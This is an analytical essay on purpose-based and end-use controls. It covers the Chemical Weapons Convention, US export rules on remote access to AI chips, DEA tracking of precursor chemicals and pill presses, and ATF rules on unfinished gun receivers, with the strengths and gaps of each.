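The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose. Under Article II, every toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

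Water companies, for example, buy chlorine by the ton to disinfect drinking water, and it is on none of the treaty's schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Under the criterion, chlorine is a chemical weapon when a soldier loads it into a barrel bomb. The criterion also covers chemicals that the drafters had never heard of. States added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only after the attack on Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, but using them as weapons already violated the treaty.

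The words about types and quantities let inspectors examine more than a person's intentions. A laboratory that says it tests gas masks can explain a few grams of nerve agent but would struggle to explain a ton. This kind of evidence is less useful for equipment, because one milling machine is a normal quantity for both a shoe factory and a missile workshop.

A purpose test can also cover far more than its drafters intended. The American statute that implements the treaty uses the same definition, and federal prosecutors applied it to Carol Anne Bond, who had spread chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle, car and mailbox. The rival suffered a minor thumb burn. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, holding that the statute did not cover a local assault of this kind.

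### Chips in foreign data centers

Section 744.24, which took effect on November 19, 2026, applies an end-use control to equipment that its owner can rent to a different customer every hour. It covers only advanced chips and related items already on the Commerce Control List, so it is not a catch-all.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ruled in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that since November 2023, shipping advanced chips to companies headquartered in China has required a license, even when the chips are for sites in other countries. A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy advanced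 chips for a data center in Malaysia, but it could rent identical chips from another data center there. BIS states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to close this route. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for the term "artificial intelligence".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export. But it requires exporters to get a license to ship chips if they know the chips will go into a data center providing a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, as with a Singapore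 subsidiary of a Beijing company. The Bureau reviews applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

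12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them would reach it. The largest AI data centers have hundreds of thousands of chips, but the threshold applies only to the computing power that covered customers receive. A data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to one Chinese company and stay below the threshold if it had no other such customers.

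An operator might try to split a large contract between several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. If two linked sites each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company, the total is 800 and the rule applies. The firm advises operators to consider keeping the computers that serve such customers separate from the rest.

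The rule also covers changes of use after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, and the seller has no reason to doubt that use. A year later, the operator wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The seller did nothing wrong, but the operator now needs a license because the regulations treat the change as a new transfer. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand. Putting them into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, since the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

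Operators that already provided this much computing power before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is a sharp change from May 2026, when, according to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS told "bona fide" data center operators that they did not need to stop using their chips until further notice, without explaining who counted as bona fide. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the new rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

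Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. This makes the operator's job harder, because the same chip can run a recommender system or train a language model. To tell whether the exemption applies, the operator has to know what the customer is running, not just the customer's name and headquarters.

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license based on destination alone, because the government did not want to rely on knowledge of the end use. Chips for a company headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The same rule removed AI model weights from the control list.

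### Checking promises after the sale

For many licensed sales, the buyer signs a statement giving the item's end use and promising not to resell it without permission. For most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, the exporter needs an end-user statement from the Chinese commerce ministry. These statements make false promises easier to punish, but they don't prevent a smuggler from signing one.

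Officials then visit some of the buyers. The 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 were about one for every seventeen license applications, and some of those checks were on buyers whose goods needed no license. Inspectors depend on the host government to let them in. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to move a company to the Unverified List if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and to start the process of adding it to the Entity List after another 60 days. Inspectors can see whether a mill is in a machine shop and can count the chips in a data center, but they need the data center operator's customer records to learn who is using those chips over the network.

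Some licenses therefore require buyers to do part of the checking. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presumptively refusing licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case. The recipient must demonstrate sufficient security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) adds that recipients must vet their own customers to keep prohibited parties from gaining remote access. The US government thus relies on Chinese data center operators to check their tenants, and how well this works depends on the operators' willingness to turn away business.

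A willful violation of the export statute carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties can reach $374,474 (as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The Justice Department said a sales manager in China had told colleagues to use another name for the customer when writing in English.

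### Sellers who prefer not to know

A seller that is liable only for what it knows has a reason to ask buyers few questions. For example, a chip distributor that never asks who rents its customers' servers can later say truthfully that it did not know who they were.

The law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The export guidance warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the end use. A policy of avoiding bad news usually increases the penalty. The same principle applies to banks that finance exports. According to MassPoint, a law and consulting firm, they may not "unreasonably rely" on a customer's assurances. Davis Polk explains that a bank that finances a deal despite red flags can have knowledge in the legal sense.

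This works well against a company that received a warning and suppressed it. It is weaker against one that never received a warning, since an exporter that sees no red flags in an order has no duty to inquire further. Cases in between are unsettled. Export Law Blog points out that the definition does not specify when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. GW Thompson Law discusses a charge based partly on an outside tip that the recipient may never have read. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have covered what a sensible exporter should have realized, but the definition still uses the older high-probability test.

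Regulators can also get around the problem by presuming the worst until the company shows otherwise. Under a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended in April, factories that make or package certain advanced chips must treat them as controlled data center chips unless they can overcome that presumption, for example by working with an approved designer. A factory with no information must then obtain some or apply for a license. The November rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The presumption removes the reward for ignorance, but it creates paperwork for every designer of a chip that only resembles a controlled one.

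There is some evidence that the earlier rules on chip sales failed on a large scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. About 760 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw one megawatt. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Servers that travel through Malaysia or Indonesia explain the gap, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent first.

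That gap alone does not prove smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The stronger evidence is that servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. The authors sell supply-chain data and rely partly on private sources, and the trade figures don't show which sellers knew where the servers were going. Still, those prices are hard to explain without a substantial flow of AI chips.

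The November rule may already be changing behavior. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues also point to a large gap, which is that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules don't apply when an American seller supplies chips to these data centers, because the chips don't leave the country.

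### The conditions that end-use control depends on

End-use control suits equipment that a technical list cannot separate into dangerous and harmless kinds. The catch-all sections apply without a performance threshold, so they do not become outdated when ordinary mills get more precise. However, end-use control requires someone who deals with the buyer and can notice that something is wrong. A manufacturer selling a few large machines a year, with installation and training, is well placed to do this, but a shop selling hard drives by the thousand is not. A website offering a free download may never deal with a buyer at all.

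Someone must also be able to discover the purpose while the law can still intervene. If a buyer changes its plans for a mill a year after delivery, the seller will probably never find out. A data center operator is better placed, because it keeps the chips, has a continuing contract with the customer and can cut the customer off. Section 744.24 takes advantage of this by putting the later license duty on the operator. The operator can still be deceived about who owns a customer or what the customer's program is doing.

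Finally, the regulator must have power over the person who holds the information. CSET notes that American export controls generally cannot cover foreigners abroad using foreign-made items, or activity wholly inside the United States with no foreign person involved. Where those controls apply, BIS can threaten an uncooperative company with the loss of future American supplies. That threat is much weaker against a buyer who already has the only machine it wants than against a data center that will need new chips next year.

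## Tracking precursor chemicals and pill presses

An exporter who sees no red flags can usually ship an unlisted item without telling anyone. American drug law requires more of companies that sell certain chemicals, which must identify the buyer, keep a record of the sale and report unusual orders to the DEA. Congress created this system in 1988 on the theory that traffickers who can hide a laboratory still have to buy ingredients from someone. It added a registration requirement in 1993.

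### List I, List II and thresholds

List I contains chemicals that illegal laboratories use and are important to making a controlled drug. Most are precursors. List II contains other chemicals that these laboratories use, many of them common solvents such as acetone. The DEA sets both lists by regulation.

According to DEA's *Revision of Import and Export Requirements for Controlled Substances, Listed Chemicals*, a company that manufactures or distributes a List I chemical must register each principal place of business. Importers and exporters need a separate registration. This comes close to licensing, because the DEA can turn down an applicant with poor safeguards or a criminal record. The annual fee is $3,699 for a manufacturer and $1,850 for a distributor, importer or exporter, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Cracks Down on Meth's Secret Ingredient*. Companies that handle only List II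 chemicals do not have to register, and neither do most companies that only use a List I chemical in their own factory.

The duties to identify buyers and keep records apply to "regulated transactions". For many chemicals, a sale is regulated only above a threshold amount, which officials set after considering "the quantities normally used for lawful purposes". Sales to the same customer within a calendar month are added together, so splitting an order within that month doesn't avoid the duties. Some List I chemicals have no threshold, so a sale of any size counts.

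Pill presses fall under the same part of the statute, with a different mix of duties.

| | Seller registers with the DEA | Seller keeps a record | Seller reports domestic sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| List I chemical | Yes | Sales above the threshold, or all sales if there is none | Suspicious ones |
| List II chemical | No | Sales above the threshold | Suspicious ones |
| Pill press | No | All sales | All sales |

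### Two orders at a chemical distributor

Suppose a furniture workshop orders 30 gallons of acetone at the beginning of the month and another 30 near the end. The first order is below the 50-gallon threshold for domestic sales, but the second brings the month's total to 60 gallons, so the distributor has to identify the workshop and record the transaction. Neither company has to register with the DEA, and if nothing looks wrong, the agency may never learn of the sales.

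The same distributor then gets an order for two kilograms of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor. The DEA added it to List I in October 2025 with no threshold, so the rules cover sales of any size (DEA, 2025). This time the distributor must be registered. The buyer describes itself as a research company and has never ordered before. Federal rules require the distributor to check that the business exists, and suggest ways to do so, such as asking a credit bureau or the local chamber of commerce. The distributor must record the date, the parties, the quantity and form of the chemical, and how it was transferred. It must keep the record for two years and let the DEA inspect and copy it.

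The statute requires a distributor to report any order that involves an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or any other circumstance that the distributor "believes may indicate" illegal use. Examples would include an order for far more than a small laboratory would need or a request for delivery to a parking lot. The distributor must report orally as soon as practicable and follow up in writing within 15 days.

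A distributor who reports an order for a List I chemical but still fills it can go to prison for up to 20 years if they had reasonable cause to believe that the buyer would make an illegal drug with it. A sensible distributor therefore refuses the order as well as reporting it. But the refused buyer can try another distributor, who has no way of knowing about the refusal unless the DEA warns them.

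### The 1988 drug convention

The United Nations drug trafficking convention of 1988, which nearly every country has joined, is the international counterpart to the American system. Article 12 obliges governments to prevent the diversion of chemicals listed in two tables. They must watch international trade for suspicious transactions and warn the other countries involved. If an importing country requests advance notice, the exporting country must notify it before a shipment of a Table I chemical leaves. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaty, assesses proposed additions to the tables, and a UN commission of member states votes on them.

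Article 13, which covers equipment, is much less detailed. It requires governments to cooperate and to take the measures they consider appropriate to prevent trade in, and diversion of, materials and equipment for making illegal drugs. It doesn't list specific machines or require notice before shipment, so a country that tracks no pill presses can still argue that it complies.

### Reporting pill presses

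In the United States, DEA's *Regulated Machines (Tableting and Encapsulating)* defines a tableting machine broadly, as any manual, semi-automatic or fully automatic equipment that may be used to press powder, granules or semi-solid material into solid tablets. The rules set no minimum speed or size, unlike the rules for machine tools, which distinguish models by number of axes and by accuracy in micrometers. Even a hobbyist's hand-operated press would seem to count.

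A domestic seller of a pill press must call the local DEA office when the customer places the order, then submit DEA Form 452 online within 15 days of shipping the press. Individuals and cash buyers must provide at least a signature, a driver's license and one other form of identification, according to DEA's *Notification of Reports for Regulated Machine Import/Export/Domestic Transfer*.

The DEA scrutinizes imports more closely. The importer must file the form at least 15 days before the press reaches port and cannot proceed until the DEA issues a transaction number. Once the machine arrives, the importer has 30 days to report the details, or less if the DEA asks sooner. If customs officers refuse to release it, the importer must report that within five business days and file again. If the importer later sells the press to a vitamin company, that sale requires a separate call and form.

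The number confirms receipt of a report, and the rules allow imports for medical, commercial, scientific or other legitimate uses. But if the DEA has already described a suspect customer to the importer, the importer needs the DEA's approval to complete a transaction with that customer, so in those few cases the report works like a license application.

After the sale, the authorities largely lose track of the machine. Possessing a press is a crime only with the state of mind that Section 843 requires, so police who find one in a garage need other evidence, such as drug residue or messages to customers. The DEA can search its records for the original sale, but presses and their parts do not have to carry serial numbers, so it may be unable to match the machine to a sale.

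Another gap is that the reporting rules cover machines but not their parts. A punch is a metal rod that compresses the powder, and a die is the mold that shapes the tablet. Traffickers need both and use them to imprint the markings of real medicines, but a seller of punches alone files no report. According to *Crapo, Moody Target Fentanyl Pill Presses in New Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, drug cartels often import presses in pieces and assemble them in the United States.

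Used machines are also hard to track. Current rules apply to those who manufacture, distribute, import or export presses, so it is somewhat unclear whether they cover a person who sells one old machine. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an advocacy group that campaigns against counterfeit drugs, searched Facebook Marketplace around three American cities and found second-hand presses and a complete production line for supplements (PSM, 2026). Amazon, eBay, Alibaba and Google have policies against such sales, but Alibaba agreed in July 2026 to pay $600 million to resolve allegations that it had failed to stop sales of illegal drugs, listed chemicals and pill presses into the United States between 2016 and 2024.

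### The STOPP Act and the bill that overtook it

The *Stop the Opioid Pill Presser and Fentanyl Act* (STOPP Act), which Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced in the U.S. House in February 2025, would close most of these gaps. Makers, importers, exporters and dealers would have to register every year, put a permanent serial number on each press covered by the rules, keep records for ten years, and enter the machine and its location in a National Pill Press Registry.

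The bill would extend these duties to "critical parts". These include punches, dies, hoppers and discharge chutes, if they are designed primarily for a tableting or capsule-filling machine, and the Attorney General could add others. The bill would also require sellers to report suspicious orders for presses and parts. Today that duty covers only chemicals. A press seller must report every sale but has no separate duty to tell the DEA that an order is suspicious.

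Two years after enactment, it would become a crime to possess a press knowing that it lacks a required serial number. An owner who already had such a press could avoid conviction by having a number engraved, selling the machine to a registered dealer or destroying it within 180 days. The duty to enter machines in the registry falls on the trade, so if a vitamin company moved its press to another state, the registry might still list the old address unless the regulations dealt with this.

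As of June 2026, the STOPP Act's latest recorded action was still its original referral to two House committees, according to wtfvote.us' *STOPP Act*. A narrower proposal has advanced further. The U.S. Senate's *Fight Illicit Pill Presses Act* (2025) would require serial numbers on presses, punches and dies, but would not create a registry or require dealers to register. In July 2026 a House committee combined the House version with two other bills as H.R. 8005, the Stop Pills That Kill Act. The committee vote was 43 to 6, according to Legis1 (2026). Congressman Gabe Evans' office announced on July 21 that the bill was going to the House floor (*Congressman Gabe Evans' Stop Pills that Kill Act Clears Committee*, 2026).

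The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8005* (July 2026 draft) would add anyone who "delivers" or "sells" a press to the people who must keep records and report. That would settle the doubt about used machines. The draft would also make it a crime to remove a serial number, or to deal in equipment knowing that its serial number has been removed. Another new offense would cover suppliers abroad who make or distribute presses for illegal drug production and know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the presses will be unlawfully imported into the United States. The maximum sentence would be eight years, or fifteen if the case involved more than 100 machines.

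Serial numbers on presses would help police trace a seized machine to its first buyer. Numbers on punches and dies look less useful, because these are small pieces of shaped steel and a machine shop with an ordinary mill can cut new ones without numbers.

In *Pallone Remarks at Health Markup of Three Bills to Address Counterfeit Drugs*, Frank Pallone (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, supported the aim of the serial-number bill but worried about criminal liability for people who do not know that someone will use a press illegally. The Biden administration had earlier asked Congress for a nationwide registry. The draft addresses part of Pallone's objection, since a person handling a press with a missing number is liable only if they know that someone removed it. His concern applies more strongly to the reporting duties, because a retired supplement maker selling one old press online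 may never have heard of Form 452.

### Stills and explosives precursors

American tax law is stricter about stills. Anyone who sets up a still for distilled spirits must register it immediately, stating its location, type, capacity, owner and purpose. The duty applies whether the alcohol is for whiskey or for fuel. Stills used only for other purposes, such as purifying water or extracting plant oils, are exempt. Having an unregistered still set up can bring up to five years in prison, even if it has not yet produced any alcohol. Officials may also require a manufacturer to tell them who will use a still before it leaves the factory.

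If an inspector finds a working spirits still that is not on the register, the prosecutor does not have to show that its owner planned to sell untaxed liquor. Police have no such advantage with pill presses. Requiring owners to register presses would be more of a burden, though. A distillery deals constantly with the tax authorities, so one more form adds little work. Owners of presses include vitamin companies, compounding pharmacies and makers of sweets, and many of them have no other dealings with the DEA.

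The European Union restricts who can buy chemicals that can go into homemade bombs. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides these explosives precursors into restricted and reportable ones. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use a restricted chemical above a stated concentration, although member states may issue licenses for some of them up to a higher limit. For hydrogen peroxide, which people use for bleaching and disinfecting, the limit is 12 percent without a license and at most 35 percent with one.

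The authority considers whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker solution would do, how the applicant will store it and whether they have a criminal record. A license lasts at most three years. Professional users do not need one, but the seller must ask them for proof of identity, their trade and the intended use, and keep this information for 18 months.

Acetone is on the European list of reportable chemicals. Anyone may buy it without a license, but shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions of any size within 24 hours. The American threshold of 50 gallons makes sense for a drug laboratory that produces in bulk, but a bomber may need only a bottle or two, so European law relies on the seller's judgment instead of a fixed quantity.

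The license requirement covers buyers whom the American system misses. An American with no record who buys slightly less than the threshold deals only with the seller. A European hobbyist who wants strong hydrogen peroxide must first explain the need to an official, and some countries refuse to license the public at all. The ban on possession also gives police grounds to act when they find the chemical in a private home, before they can prove a plan to build a bomb.

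### Drug supply after precursor controls

The best evidence that precursor controls can work comes from May 1995, when the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors for methamphetamine in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared prices, purity, hospital records, treatment admissions and arrests before and after the shutdown. Because it was sudden, they could separate its effects from slower trends in drug use.

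The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and treatment admissions fell by 35 percent. The study found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

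The intervention had a large but brief effect. More than half of the supply ran through two companies, an advantage that few later interventions have had. Once traffickers had found other sources, the DEA could not repeat the operation by closing two more companies.

Later laws targeted small laboratories that extracted precursors from cold medicines. Since 2006 federal law has required American pharmacies to keep medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check the buyer's identification, log each sale and limit how much one person buys. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that adopted similar rules at different times. They estimated that the rules reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36 percent, but found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine. The drug increasingly came from large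 producers in Mexico, who did not get their precursors from American pharmacies. Fewer home laboratories still means fewer fires, burns and contaminated houses.

The evidence on fentanyl is harder to interpret. Pallone reports that overdose deaths in the United States fell by nearly 28 percent from 2023 to 2024 and credits treatment and harm reduction, including naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Vangelov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the Illicit Fentanyl Trade Experience a Supply Shock?* that a shortage of the drug contributed. They point to falling purity and a similar decline in deaths in Canada, and suggest that Chinese action against sellers of precursors may have helped cause the shortage. Both explanations could be right, but we can't tell from either how much the American lists achieved.

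Seizures are also a poor measure of success, because a fall could mean that traffickers made fewer pills, switched to powder or got better at hiding the pills. The DEA seized more than 111 million counterfeit pills in 2024 and 2025 together, and it reported seizing 47 million fentanyl pills in 2025. Seizures may therefore have been higher in 2024, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same pills.

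Counts of presses are much smaller. PSM found records of customs seizing 16 pill presses between February and July 2026, down from 32 in the first half of 2025. Seizures of dies and molds stayed at roughly 300 in both periods. This could reflect a shift toward importing parts, but numbers this small can also change because one port searches more parcels. The DEA separately seized 29 presses in about a month in early 2026.

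Even a few pill presses that escape tracking can do great damage. In June 2026 a New York jury convicted two men of running a business that pressed counterfeit pills in residential basements. Over two and a half years they had sold more than a million pills to people in all 50 states. In a separate case that May, prosecutors charged two men with importing protonitazene, a powerful synthetic opioid, from China and pressing it into pills. The second operation did not need an American distributor of listed precursors, and the press was one of the few things its organizers still had to obtain in the United States.

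### Unlisted chemicals

Traffickers can use a list of controlled chemicals to see which ones to avoid. After Mexico effectively banned pseudoephedrine in 2008, the large methamphetamine producers there switched to other starting materials. Regulators listed some of those, and the producers switched again, to closely related chemicals that were not yet on any list, which chemists call designer precursors. Many of these have no known lawful use, and companies make them only because they are not yet controlled.

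Listing chemicals one at a time takes much longer than a laboratory needs to order a different one. The UN commission added 1-boc-4-piperidone to the treaty's tables in March 2024, and the American rule followed about eighteen months later.

Regulators have responded by listing families of related chemicals. In the same 2024 session, the UN commission added two groups of closely related chemicals, 16 in all, including some not known to be used by traffickers. The American entry for 1-boc-4-piperidone also covers its salts and mixtures containing any amount of it, so sellers can't avoid the rule by diluting it. A 2026 DEA rule on a methamphetamine precursor treats mixtures the same way. The International Narcotics Control Board also keeps a watch list of unscheduled chemicals, with definitions that extend to their derivatives, and asks companies to watch for them voluntarily.

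Listing a whole family of chemicals is easy when none of them has a legitimate use. It is harder when the family includes something that drug companies or plastics makers buy by the ton, because every supplier then has to register and keep records. It also depends on regulators guessing correctly which related chemicals an illicit chemist will try, since the chemist can avoid the controls by finding just one that the definition doesn't cover.

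Congress has also considered a rule based on purpose. The PRESS Act would let prosecutors charge foreign suppliers who import unlisted precursors intending to make illegal drugs. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose, the rule would cover chemicals nobody has thought of yet. But it would give honest distributors no list to check orders against, and prosecutors would again have to prove what the supplier knew.

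### Where tracking works

Tracking works best on items that criminals need and few other people buy. A new customer for a rare precursor stands out among a distributor's regular clients in a way that a new customer for acetone does not. The threshold helps by excluding small purchases from tracking, but only if criminals need larger amounts than ordinary buyers do.

Tracking also works better when buyers have to come back. A laboratory uses up its chemicals, and each order gives the seller another chance to notice a growing quantity or a changed address. A pill press can run for years after one sale, so if the seller misses the signs then, there may be no later chance to notice them. This is the strongest argument for serial numbers and for a registry that records each owner of the machine.

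The number of sellers matters because each has to follow the rules and some have to report. In 1995, action against two suppliers was enough to disrupt the methamphetamine market. Thousands of online shops selling dies, many of them abroad, are harder to supervise, so it may be more useful to place a duty on the marketplace where they all advertise or the customs office that opens the parcels.

Finally, the reports help only if someone reads them and acts on them. A report that a press was sold to a residential address in New York becomes useful if an investigator compares it with other sales, notices that the buyer has no legitimate reason to make tablets, and intervenes before the buyer has made the first hundred thousand pills.

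## Licensing gun makers and marking guns instead of licensing machines

United States federal law licenses people who make guns for a living and requires them to mark the guns they make. It does not require anyone to get permission to own a lathe, a mill or a 3D printer, although each can make gun parts. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a manufacturer as a person "engaged in the business" of making firearms for sale or distribution, which means making them as a regular trade, mainly for profit.

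Such a company applies for a license to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The license lasts three years, and a company with several sites needs one for each, according to ATF's *Manufacturing NFA Firearms*, a handbook chapter. The company must put a serial number on the frame or receiver of every gun, in a way that nobody can easily remove. ("Frame" is the usual word for the receiver of a handgun.)

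A serial number helps trace a gun only if someone has kept the records that go with it. When police recover a gun, ATF uses the number to find the dealer who sold it, and the dealer's records name the first buyer. *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026) explains that dealers keep these records and give them to ATF only when they go out of business. ATF can then search them by serial number but not by name, because federal law forbids a national registry of gun owners.

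Dealers currently have to keep the records indefinitely. In 2026 ATF proposed a limit of 20 or 30 years, which Parsons estimates could hinder about 50,000 traces a year. The estimate was published by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, but some traces would fail under either limit because guns often last longer than 30 years.

### Guns made for personal use

A person who makes a gun for personal use is not in the business of making guns, so federal law requires neither a license nor a serial number. Crump (2026), in *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule*, notes that the gun must not be for sale or go to anyone legally barred from having guns. Separate federal laws restrict machine guns and guns that metal detectors cannot find, whoever makes them.

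This exemption mattered less when making a receiver took a machinist's skill. Companies then began selling almost-finished receivers, known as "blanks" or "80% receivers," which lacked a few holes or the cavity that holds the trigger parts. ATF did not class them as firearms, so a buyer could order one without a background check and finish it with common power tools. Police and gun-control groups call the result a ghost gun, a working firearm with no serial number and no record of sale.

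### ATF Ruling 2015-1

Some buyers of blanks lacked tools, or the confidence to use them, and took the blank to a machine shop. The customer owned the blank and the shop owned the mill, so it was unclear which of them was making the gun. According to Small Arms Review's *ATF Publishes Ruling 2015-1 with New Rules*, ATF's longstanding position was that a shop working on parts supplied by customers did not need a manufacturer's license. ATF (2015) reversed this position in Ruling 2015-1.

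ATF first had to decide whether finishing a blank counts as manufacturing. The Gun Control Act doesn't define the word, so ATF defined it as making a product suitable for use, an ordinary meaning that a federal appeals court had already applied. An AR-15 blank cannot hold a trigger until someone cuts a cavity for it, so the person who cuts the cavity is manufacturing. Drilling holes to mount a telescopic sight doesn't count, because the gun works without one.

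The second requirement is sale or distribution, which was harder to establish because the shop only gives customers back their own property. ATF reasoned that a customer brings in a blank, which is not legally a firearm, and leaves with a finished receiver, which is, so the shop distributes a firearm when it hands the receiver over. A gunsmith who repairs a rifle doesn't distribute a firearm, because the customer gets the same rifle back. Nor does a gunsmith who does contract work for a licensed manufacturer, provided that the manufacturer has already marked the gun and gets it back afterwards.

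ATF also argued that letting shops finish blanks without a license would defeat the purpose of the law. A customer could buy an unregulated casting, pay a professional to do the difficult machining and leave with an untraceable gun. ATF called it absurd that the shop would avoid the marking rules only because its customer had no license.

ATF has held that a shop that lets customers run its machine still needs a license if it "controls access to, and use of," the equipment. ATF was considering an arrangement in which the customer brings a blank, pays a fee and starts the mill under the shop's supervision, perhaps at a gun show stall. It regards the business as the manufacturer and the customer as merely assisting, even if the customer owns the metal and starts the machine.

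John Pierce, Esq.'s *May a machine shop allow customers to use their machinery* describes how Pierce had to advise a client against a plan to offer such a service. NRA-ILA (2015), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected to the costs. Licensed manufacturers also had to pay for an annual registration under the State Department's arms rules, and a gun whose owner lived in another state had to go back through a dealer in that state. The group expected some small gunsmiths to give up machining work.

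The ruling covers shops that let customers use their machines to make guns. It doesn't settle the case of a community workshop where one member quietly mills a receiver between other jobs, and the workshop could reasonably argue that it is not in the gun business. It also doesn't cover a company that sells a mill outright, because the buyer then controls the machine. Similarly, a developer keeps control of an AI model it hosts but gives up control of copies when it releases the weights.

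### When a part becomes a firearm

Ruling 2015-1 applied to the shops, but the blanks stayed on sale. To regulate the blanks, ATF had to define how finished a receiver must be to count as a firearm. The Gun Control Act defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and the frame or receiver of such a weapon. That definition clearly covers a finished receiver but not a plain block of aluminum.

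In 2022 ATF adopted a rule that extended its definitions to kits and to partly complete frames and receivers that a buyer can readily finish. Companies that sell them must get licenses, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. "Readily" means fairly quickly, easily and efficiently. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) reports on the eight factors used to judge this, including how long the work takes and what skill and equipment it needs.

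Crump notes that an unfinished receiver can also become subject to the rule if the seller includes instructions or a jig (a template that holds the part and guides the drill). A plain forging or a flat sheet with no marks showing where to cut generally remains unregulated. The rule doesn't set a fixed number of minutes of work or holes that a seller could check a product against.

Two gun owners, a manufacturer, a retailer and an advocacy group challenged the rule. The Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch described an unfinished frame and wrote that an "ordinary person, using ordinary tools, can finish the frame in ..." according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the majority had rewritten the statute.

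The Court held only that the rule was "not facially inconsistent" with the Gun Control Act, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The challengers had attacked the whole rule, and they lost because the Act covers at least some kits and unfinished frames. Sellers could still argue that a particular product needs too much work to be covered. The Court also did not decide whether the rule violates the Constitution.

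The challengers then raised the constitutional question before Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas, whose earlier ruling the Supreme Court had overturned. On August 17, 2026, he held that the rule is too vague and that it violates the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms because it restricts the parts people need to make their own guns. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that the order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and only for some of the company's products. Other sellers still have to follow the rule.

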